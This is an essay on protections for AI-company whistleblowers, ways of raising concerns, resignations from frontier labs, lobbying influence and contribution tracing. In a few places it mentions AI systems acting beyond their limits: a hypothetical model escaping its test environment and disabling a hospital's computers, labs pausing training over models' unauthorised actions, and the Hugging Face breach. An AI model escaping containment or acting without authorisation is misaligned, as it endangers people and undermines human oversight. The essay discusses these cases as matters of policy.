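
### Three invented disclosures

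Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco also sells its models in Europe, and three people want to report something about it.

The first is a risk assessor on the safety team. A model got out of its test environment and shut down a hospital's computers, a patient was seriously injured, and managers decided to tell nobody. The second is an engineer who works on the chatbot. The company plans to release a model with safeguards that are easy to bypass, and she thinks attackers could use it to contaminate a town's water and make about 30 people ill. The company has described the risk truthfully, and the plan breaks no American law. The third works for a testing firm that the company hired. She found in testing that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the company published the opposite result.

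The table assumes that each person reports to an authority that the law in question allows. The European and British rows assume that the person works in the EU or the UK.

| Law | Risk assessor: concealed incident | Engineer: dangerous but lawful plan | Contracted evaluator: falsified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | No, because the plan breaks no law | Probably against her own firm, but not against the AI company |
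| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, because of her job and the size of the danger | No, because she works for another firm |
| Federal AI bill, as introduced | Probably, as a danger | Probably, unless the company's response counts as appropriate | Probably not against the AI company |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Yes | Only if the plan breaches the AI Act | Yes |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Yes | Probably against her own firm; doubtful against the AI company |
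| US civil service and intelligence rules | No, she is not an official | No, she is not an official | No, she is not an official |

The engineer's legal protection depends heavily on details that have little to do with the danger. If the company had told the public that the safeguards were hard to bypass, it might have broken SB 53's rule against false statements, and section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting it. If she worked in the company's New York office, New York law would probably protect her even without a false statement, because it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. LawAI describes a similar law in Illinois.

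The AI company doesn't employ the evaluator, so it can't fire her. But it can cut off her firm's access to its models or cancel the contract, and her own managers may want her to keep quiet for that reason. The EU directive deals with this best, because it treats cancelling a contract as retaliation and also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for. A self-employed tester with a direct contract would do better under the federal bill, which covers independent contractors.

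A "yes" in the table means the person would have a legal claim, not that she would keep her job. Employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and proving retaliation could take her years. California's 90-day presumption might not help her if she reported a danger that broke no law.

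### The case against broad protection

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. If the law protected every disclosure about an AI model, a company could hire a rival's engineer, obtain the rival's methods and claim that the disclosure was whistleblowing. LawAI warns that this would be unfair and would discourage research. Publicity can also create the danger that a whistleblower wants to prevent. A newspaper article explaining how to get a model's help with a pathogen would help readers who intend harm, and foreign governments would like to know how a company protects its model weights, the files that make a trained model work.

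Employees can also be wrong. An engineer may see an alarming test result and not know that another team has already fixed the flaw. A false alarm could delay a useful product or take up the time of the few officials able to investigate a real problem. Some employees might report a concern because they expect their manager to fire them for poor work.

Most statutes deal with secrecy by limiting who may receive the information. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, for instance, gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53's new danger standard protects a risk assessor at an AI company from being fired for reporting a catastrophic but lawful danger. But if the report contains trade secrets, the assessor may not have the federal immunity, because no violation of law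 is suspected. Legislators could fix this by extending the immunity to any report that SB 53 or the federal bill protects.

A mistaken report is usually protected if the person's belief was reasonable. The words "substantial and specific" exclude vague fears. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. California's 90-day presumption gives some temporary protection to poor performers who make a report, but the employer can overcome it with evidence of a genuine reason for the dismissal, such as bad reviews from before the report.

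These limits seem reasonable to me only on one condition, which is that someone competent receives the reports.

 

Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive whistleblower reports to have technical experts, because an attorney general's office may have nobody who can judge whether a company rigged a model evaluation. They also cite research that found whistleblowers uncovered about 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncovered 16.5%. Fraud is probably easier to recognise than a dangerous model, so AI whistleblowers may not do as well.

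Even supporters of whistleblowers disagree about whether the law should ever protect an AI company employee who goes public. Gitau and colleagues would protect going public when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, but never for classified information. Ganz and Koch, who both also worked on that analysis, advise against asking for this protection in a guide they published the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. MacLean's case is at least a partial precedent, since for decades Congress has let most civil servants speak to the press about unclassified dangers. Companies would object that their trade secrets need more protection than a flight schedule. A narrow rule could meet much of that objection by protecting an employee who reveals that a danger exists and that the company ignored it, but not one who publishes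 the technical details.

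## Raising a concern, staying or resigning

Whistleblower law mostly helps after a company has punished someone. What an employee does in the first few days can affect whether the company retaliates and whether anyone fixes the problem.

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI company in San Francisco reads the safety report for a model that will go on sale in a week. The report describes tests on the final version, but she remembers testing an earlier one.

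### Before telling anyone

She should start by writing down what she saw, separately from what she inferred. She saw one version number in the test log on 3 September and a different one in the report on 10 September. She infers that nobody repeated the tests and that her managers know. An investigator can check the version numbers in minutes. If she presents her inferences as fact and one turns out to be wrong, her manager has an excuse to dismiss everything else.

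The note itself can get her into trouble. The company can read anything on its laptops, and keeping test results in a notebook at home may breach her confidentiality agreement. Until a lawyer can advise her on what to keep, it is safer to write down dates and events without technical detail.

Next, she can check with a colleague, if that is safe. She might ask, "Which version did we test in the end?", an ordinary question at work, and learn that another team repeated the tests on Tuesday. It isn't safe if the colleague helped make the decision, or if so few people know about the tests that the question would identify her later. The colleague takes a risk too. Gitau and colleagues point out that even the proposed federal whistleblower bill would not explicitly protect someone who helps another person make a disclosure.

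If the colleague can't explain the difference, she should see a lawyer before she copies or sends anything. She needs her own lawyer because the company's lawyers represent the company. She may want to copy files because evidence can disappear, but companies record downloads and may fire her for the download, whatever she found. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, giving alleged leaking as its reason. A lawyer can work out whether the company has broken a law, which affects whom she can safely tell, and can demand that the company preserve the log.

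### Choosing whom to tell

Her report should ask for something specific, in this case a corrected sentence or a new round of tests before the release.

| Channel | What it can fix | Main risk | When to try another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A mistake, often within a day | The manager made the decision and now knows who objects | The manager refuses, or the release is too close to wait for an answer |
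| Internal hotline | A problem that the manager caused or ignored | The company investigates itself, and the details may reveal who sent an anonymous report | Two monthly updates contain no findings |
| Board | A decision by senior executives, including a release date | Directors may hear the executives' side first | No independent director will look into it |
| Regulator | A breach of the law | The investigation is slow, or nobody there understands the tests | The regulator lacks the power to act, or misses its deadline for a reply |
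| Legislator | A gap in the law, or a regulator that does nothing | The complaint becomes a party dispute | The office stops following up |
| Press | A danger that people with authority have ignored | She has the least legal protection and can't take the story back | Usually the last resort |

She doesn't have to go through these in order. A manager could settle the question about versions in an afternoon, so it makes sense to start there unless the manager wrote the misleading sentence. A hotline that sends monthly updates is too slow for a release next week. If she thought the model could kill people soon after its release, she should go to a regulator at once. The laws in California and the EU allow this for a suspected breach.

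Reaching the board is difficult because most employees have never met a director. The quarterly reports that California requires could reach the directors months after a model's release. A letter from an employee's lawyer to the independent directors would be faster.

A single legislator can't order the company to do anything, but can ask it awkward questions in public, as Senator Hawley did after the Hugging Face incident. California's whistleblower laws don't name individual legislators among the people an employee can safely tell, so she would need advice about telling one, too.

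A journalist can promise not to name her but can't stop the company from working out which five people had seen the log. She can reduce the risk by describing the danger without handing over documents, and by agreeing beforehand on what the article will say about her.

### Company policies and outside help

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In it, the company offered a hotline for anonymous reports, promised not to retaliate against people who reported in good faith, and confirmed that employees could go to government agencies. In its scaling policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it, and a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop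 staff from raising safety concerns. Google's and Meta's codes of conduct offer general helplines for reporting misconduct.

Such promises can cover dangers that break no law, but they are hard to enforce because the company usually decides whether it has kept them. An employee should find out who reads the reports, whether that person can delay a release, and who handles a report about that person. Companies also revise these policies. It is best to read the current version early, partly because the company's logs may record a visit to the hotline's page the day before an anonymous report.

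Several non-profits offer independent help. AIWI lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions that reveal nothing confidential. The evaluator could ask whether results from an earlier version of a model normally hold for the final one. The answer might show that she has nothing to report. AIWI also helps insiders find lawyers.

Psst lets people deposit an account of what they know in an encrypted "digital safe". Its lawyers look for deposits about the same problem, so that several people can come forward together. This helps with the fear of going first, which also keeps people from signing open letters. The Signals Network offers legal and psychological help, security advice and contacts with journalists to people who have spoken out or decided to. An employer might still treat a deposit or a conversation as a breach of contract, which is another reason to see a lawyer first.

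Money and immigration status can determine whether an employee can leave. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A legal defence fund can pay for a lawyer, and a grant can cover rent for six months, but neither can extend the visa. The employee needs a new employer who is ready to sponsor them, ideally before they resign. Universities and research non-profits could help by interviewing people while they are still employed. Anyone planning to leave should also check when their next shares vest and how long their savings would last, and read the exit agreement before signing it.

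### Exit, voice and loyalty

The evaluator has a specific complaint that someone can investigate. A hotline is little help to an employee who has come to believe that their company shouldn't be building superintelligence at all, and who has to decide whether to stay.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Managers find complaints harder to ignore when they know the person complaining could leave, but that person can carry out the threat to leave only once. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

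He was interested in cases where leaving doesn't get a person away from the problem. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town with bad public schools. Similarly, an AI researcher who thinks the technology could kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before. Such a person has a reason to keep raising concerns, whether they stay or leave.

But raising concerns can become a routine that changes nothing. Hirschman gave the example of Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Johnson is said to have greeted him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Moyers could feel he had spoken up and Johnson could feel he had listened, while the bombing went on. A safety researcher whose objections everyone expects at every launch meeting may be in the same position.

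### Four departures from AI companies

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had done so but were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful.

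Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as a stunt to raise Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". He was therefore giving an informed opinion rather than reporting misconduct. A headline in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he had spent three years at "the lab", which suggests he had seen much more of Anthropic's conduct than he had.

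Two senior colleagues supported Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Their posts gave Coxon's claims much of their credibility, because neither could be dismissed as uninformed about the company or as a resentful former employee.

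Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post and was about to join the model evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that the public won't support slowing AI down unless people can see what happens inside the companies. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wants companies to report near-misses as well as incidents, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check their safety frameworks against minimum standards. METR has already investigated the Hugging Face incident, so Benton may keep some access to information without working for a company that is racing to develop AI.

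David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants. Robinson thinks OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. An employee can ask a manager to correct a sentence in a safety report, but none of the channels in the table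 is well suited to changing how a whole company works.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Benton but didn't explain why until late November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining in October 2024 and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Each step made sense to people who trusted Anthropic more than its rivals. But this reasoning also gave them a motive to keep thinking badly of the rivals, because if OpenAI became more responsible, Anthropic would have less excuse for racing it.

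Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next large training run, moving researchers to safety work and bringing in external evaluators. The letter is useful partly because it isn't an attack. But like anyone who has left, Zarkesh now has reasons to believe that leaving was right, which weakens the account. Zarkesh describes the opposite bias while still at the company, and writes that the extent of this "motivated reasoning" became clear only after leaving.

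### Bengio's case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, addressed an appeal to AI company researchers on 8 October. It is a letter rather than a formal argument, but Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, relies on roughly these premises:

1. AI companies are building systems that they can't reliably control, and recent incidents show this.
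2. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
3. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship.
4. Neither the chief executives nor governments are on course to fix this in time.
5. The claim that one company or country must get there first fails, because none of them is prepared to build such systems safely.
6. People who leave have somewhere better to work.

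He concludes that employees who truly put safety first should leave.

The first premise is well supported, since Marks, who stayed, says much the same. The second is stronger than Bengio needs. All research on advanced AI carries some risk, including research at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI. He could instead claim that the present risk is far too high, which anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate will probably grant.

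People who stay are most likely to disagree with the third premise. Safety work can be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow anything down. A researcher who finds a way to stop a model from breaking out of its test environment has made that model less dangerous, even if the company ships it on time. Bengio could reply that the company then feels safe enough to train a more dangerous one. Which effect is larger probably varies by project, and nobody has measured it.

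The fifth premise supports the conclusion that companies should stop racing, but not that a particular safety researcher at one of them should resign. Bengio needs the third and sixth premises for that. Whether the sixth is true depends on the researcher. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but a specialist in monitoring a company's internal AI agents might have little to monitor at LawZero. Bengio also makes clear that he is recruiting for LawZero, his own organisation.

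He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue his research. His admission is good evidence that intelligent people can fool themselves about their work, but it doesn't show which people now at the companies are doing so.

### The case for staying

A safety researcher who resigns soon loses sight of what the company is doing, and within a few months their knowledge of its models is out of date. Benton complains that outsiders can't see frontier AI development. That is a reason for stronger disclosure rules, but until those exist, it is also a reason for some worried people to stay in their jobs.

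Another argument for staying is that a company in a hurry may allow only a few precautions that take little time or money, and leave them to the handful of employees who care enough to build them. If ten people would do this work and four leave, the company may go without some of the precautions. Four resignations in a company of several thousand could therefore have a disproportionately large effect on safety.

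Resignations also change the makeup of a team. Suppose 12 members of a 20-person safety team think the company is moving too fast. Six of them resign, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one applicant in three shares their view. The worried members have gone from a majority of 12 to a minority of about eight. If the team's head asks whether anyone objects to the next release, the answer may be different.

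In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues that plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, and assumes that whoever takes the place of a worried researcher won't care about the risk of extinction. He recommends that people state publicly, before taking such a job, what would make them resign, and that they resign together with colleagues if it happens. This is good advice because a broken promise is harder to explain away when other people know what was promised. For example, a researcher might write that they will leave if the company releases a model that its own safety framework requires it to hold back.

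But the argument from replacement depends on the job. When someone who makes a company's models more capable resigns, the company slows down only if they are hard to replace, so being hard to replace strengthens Bengio's case for leaving. For a safety researcher, being hard to replace weakens that case, because the company would lose more safety work. Bengio's appeal therefore has more force for people who train the models than for people who test them, though many jobs involve both.

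Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, raised a broader objection at the end of October. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) opposes the view that people, companies and countries should stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA), even if everyone else carries on. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts. A six-month lead would give them six months to study nearly superintelligent systems before a less careful company caught up. To use a pause this way, they would need both a lead and good safety teams, and they could lose both if staff resigned.

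In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, starts from the simpler rule that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since both want a global pause.

A harder problem for Alexander is that every company can believe it is the careful one. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the backup plan is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic one, because under both, the good side tries to build dangerous AI before the bad side does. If everyone followed such a plan, everyone would race. Alexander answered that he put a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second, and accepted that they might fail to agree on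 one (Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Zarkesh's letter suggests this failure is quite likely, because a company that justifies its work by distrusting its rivals will struggle to make a deal with them.

People weighing these arguments are also under pressure to prefer the ones for staying. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) observes that working with the companies has brought more money and status than criticising them. He gives the example of junior safety researchers who are careful about what they say because they may want a job at one of these companies. His evidence is mostly what he has seen and heard, but the incentive is obvious enough. A person who decides to stay could guard against this pressure by asking a friend outside the industry to review the decision with them every six months.

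### What the resignations changed

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new AI safety rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Public attention surged after the post and rose further when chief executives called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

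Several AI researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and few people outside the field noticed, though Mowshowitz takes it as obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says the reaction was stronger this time because the Hugging Face incident and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive by September. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, also links the reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and admits that he thought little of the resignation when he first heard about it.

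The breach doesn't fully explain the reaction either. Benton announced his departure from the same company two weeks earlier, when the breach was already public, and drew a much smaller reaction. Coxon's warning was blunter, he had given up his shares, and Hubinger and Marks backed him within a day or so. Luck probably played a part too. With only two cases to compare, we can say at most that the incidents made a large reaction possible and Coxon's post triggered it.

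Coxon's resignation most clearly affected other insiders. Benton wrote that it had made him want to say more about his own reasons. Hubinger and Marks responded directly to Coxon, and a month later Bengio quoted him on the fatalism of colleagues who stayed. They all already knew about the danger, but Coxon gave them an occasion to speak when people were listening.

Whether Coxon influenced the chief executives is much less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* weeks before he resigned. By the time Nolan's article on the resignation appeared, both companies had paused some training to investigate their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to that letter, so Coxon can't have caused those pauses. The calls for a slowdown that followed his post might have come anyway, though perhaps later or in milder terms. Zarkesh doesn't give a cause for Anthropic's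 decision to delay its next large training run, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the resignations from that of the incidents.

The resignations did not stop the companies from training new models or raising money. In the week of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. On 19 November, two months after Coxon's warning, Anthropic sold shares to the public for more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

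## Keeping inside advocacy accountable and measuring its effect

When Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, his former colleagues could say whether his account of Anthropic was fair, and two of them did. A private memo to a minister's adviser may have only one reader. If it contains a mistake, or if a company with a stake in the policy paid for it, that reader has to notice without help.

### Advice that nobody else sees

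Kissinger told Meselson in 1969 that acting quietly had made it hard for opponents of giving up germ weapons to mobilise. Few people now regret that the United States gave them up, but officials could also act quietly to advance a policy that deserved opposition.

The harm is smaller when the result is public. Anyone can read and criticise the threshold question in the Hiroshima form, whoever proposed it. Outsiders can't do the same for the August framework on testing American models because many of its details are confidential, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

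Secrecy also lets poor advice survive. A commenter on Charbel's post about inside advocacy, who works in the same French policy circles, argued that private work has no "correction loop" because nobody criticises it, its failures stay hidden, and the people who did it badly keep their reputations. The post itself received public criticism that a memo with one reader would not. The commenter doubted that CeSIA had caused much of what the post listed, and Charbel added a note that CeSIA had not been in the vast majority of the rooms where those decisions were made.

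Private advice can still meet opposition inside a government. Kissinger made every department argue both sides in 1969, so a Pentagon expert would probably have challenged a weak claim from Meselson. A weak claim is more likely to go unchallenged when an official relies on one trusted adviser, because an official who has stopped checking the adviser's motives may also stop checking the facts.

### Advisers who soften the message

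The same commenter thought that trusted advisers learn not to raise disturbing topics, and so end up slowing action on AI risk. They can do this without lying. Suppose an adviser writes "serious incidents" when she means AI systems escaping human control. The minister accepts the memo, and the adviser starts the next one from the milder phrase. After a year, the minister may reasonably believe that the experts aren't very worried.

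Nobody has measured how common this is. Advisers may overestimate the risk of being frank. British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement on extinction despite predictions that nobody would, and Andy Burnham read out his own testing institute's warning in public. But we are less likely to hear about an adviser whom a minister quietly dropped for saying the same thing.

As a check, a colleague can compare the adviser's private memos with their public statements once a year. If the memos are consistently milder, the adviser has been giving the minister a different opinion from the one they hold.

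### What 17 interviews found about company influence

Companies use the same private channels, usually with more staff and money. The fear is *capture*, in which a public body serves the interests of those it should oversee. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it more precisely as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a rule that serves the public interest has not captured them.

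The interviewers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and researchers, six with American advocacy groups, think tanks and funders, and four with European and British think tanks. The interviewers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

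| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, panels and salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or lending computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Sharing favourable examples while withholding details of how models are made |
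| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time. Only one mentioned flooding officials with more information than they could assess.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, more than the classic kind of capture, in which large firms obtain strict rules that keep out small ones. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars anyway. This is some evidence against the common complaint that safety rules are a plot by the leading companies, though the experts spoke before most of those rules existed.

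The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much policy it changed. The table of options may also have prompted some answers, and the sample wasn't random. Capture is also hard to diagnose, because the experts named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts preventing harm first could disagree about whether a weak rule counts as capture.

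Safety advocates also use at least the first two channels. Scott Wiener first heard about AI risk at dinners and salons, and an advocate who persuades a ministry to think about loss of control is setting its agenda. Any rule against hidden influence should therefore apply to advocates too.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding universities and auditors independently of the companies, and giving outside groups access before officials draft anything. They also suggest stricter ethics rules and more disclosure, although most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough. One expert had been to dinners where hosts stretched the gift limits "to their broadest definition". Many of them saw no practical way to counter the influence of status. Wei and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary, and nobody has tested them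 on AI policy.

### Company money and people since 2024

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In early 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, Fortune (2026) reported. By the second quarter they had about two lobbyists for every three members of Congress, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

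Meta spent the most of the six that quarter, nearly $6 million, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, by Issue One's figures. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more that quarter than a year earlier.

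In the same article, the head of an AI safety group exaggerates in saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, among other subjects, and met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying reports list the subjects but generally not what the company asked for, so the public can't tell from them whether a company wanted a stricter or weaker standard.

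Election spending is larger. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups opposed each other, as in Alex Bores's primary, so the industry is less united than the total suggests. Lobbying figures may also miss the most effective contacts, because a chief executive's phone call to the president, like those that reportedly helped to stop the May order, costs almost nothing.

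People also move between government and AI companies. In 2024 the experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Some expected it to become more common once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. Wei and colleagues gave the example of Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. In 2026, Matt Clifford left British public service for Anthropic, and Collin Burns left Anthropic and spent a few days at the American testing centre.

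These cases don't show how common such moves are, but they do show that a government that bans hiring from AI companies would lose people who understand the models. It can instead hire them, keep them out of decisions about their former employers, and limit their lobbying after they leave government. One expert warned that ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to spot a conflict of interest, so those offices need some technical training.

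### Rules for people who advise in private

An adviser should disclose funders and personal interests at the top of the memo, where the official will see them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known article on evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Their arguments may have been sound, but a policymaker who knew about those ties might have read them differently.

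The legal rules vary a lot. US federal law can require an organisation to register if an employee spends at least a fifth of their time lobbying, while the British register covers consultants but not a charity's own staff. Members of the US House and their aides mostly can't accept even a cheap lunch from an organisation that employs lobbyists. British civil servants must serve ministers of any party, so an advocate shouldn't ask one to help a campaign against the government. Anyone who is unsure should ask the institution's ethics office first.

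It also helps to write every memo as if a newspaper might print it. The adviser can leave a software flaw or a dangerous biological detail out of the public version, but should be willing to defend the argument and the request publicly. A sentence that would embarrass the adviser if published probably shouldn't be in the private version either.

Before sending the memo to the official, the adviser can pay someone who opposes the policy to spend a day looking for mistakes. If the memo asks companies to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, for example, a reviewer who has run a company's security team might object that nobody knows the cause that soon. The adviser could then change the request to a short notice within 72 hours and a full report after 30 days. If the reviewer still disagrees, the adviser should tell the official about the remaining objection and, with the reviewer's permission,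 say who raised it.

Finally, an adviser needs contacts in more than one party. This protects access and also keeps the adviser honest, because two officials who receive memos on the same subject can compare them. The adviser may stress cyberattacks to one and jobs to the other, but the facts and the stated level of risk should match.

### Tracing a contribution

An honest adviser can still be wrong about having had any influence. *Contribution tracing* is a way to check. The evaluator states in advance what evidence would confirm or refute a causal claim, estimates how likely that evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, and only then goes looking. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

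odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Evidence that would be just as likely whether or not the advocacy worked doesn't help show its effect, however impressive it looks. A photograph of an adviser with the minister is usually an example.

Charbel writes that CeSIA "made sure" that the new Hiroshima form would include a question on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, as well as questions on protecting whistleblowers. The form does include the threshold question, but it is worth testing whether it would have done so if CeSIA had not proposed it.

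There are at least two other explanations. Officials could have taken the question from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The form's question is almost the same, but uses "unreasonable", a word from the form's first version, instead of "intolerable". The OECD names the Seoul commitments in a footnote to the question, and its launch announcement describes the new version as aligned with other voluntary commitments.

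Another contributor could have proposed it instead, such as an organisation or expert the OECD consulted. Brookings published recommendations for the framework four months before the launch. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had joined the partners' community around the Hiroshima process in October 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process*.

The percentages below are my guesses. The middle columns give the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if the explanation in that row is true.

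| Explanation | Before | Wording follows Seoul | CeSIA claims credit | No separate whistleblower question | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA's proposal made the difference | 10% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Officials took it from Seoul themselves | 50% | 90% | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Another contributor supplied it | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 25% |

The last column is the product of the other numbers in each row, scaled so that the three results add up to 100%. The odds on CeSIA's claim rise from 1:9 to about 1:4.

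The wording by itself slightly lowers the odds, because officials copying from Seoul would almost certainly have produced it. CeSIA might have borrowed it too, since Charbel likes to offer officials language from documents governments have already accepted. His claim of credit raises the odds the most, because a false one could embarrass him with the officials he depends on. But he made it after the form was public, and someone who had suggested a threshold question could sincerely believe it had worked. The whistleblower column counts against his claim, because the finished form's only reference to the subject is a mention of confidential channels for staff concerns, as an example under training. He may have meant that mention, or a question that officials later cut.

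A result of 20% doesn't mean Charbel is probably lying. He may have proposed this exact question and still made no difference, because an official was already copying it from the Seoul text. The result also depends heavily on the starting guess. Someone who starts at 30%, perhaps because they know how closely CeSIA worked with the drafters, ends at 49%.

I also chose these numbers after seeing the evidence, which contribution tracing is supposed to prevent. CeSIA could still run a proper test with evidence that isn't public. Suppose it looks for an email proposing the question, dated before the first draft that contained it. The chance that such an email exists might be 90% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, since CeSIA could have proposed a question that someone else was already adding. Finding the email would triple the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, while finding none would cut them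 to 1 to 28, or about 3%.

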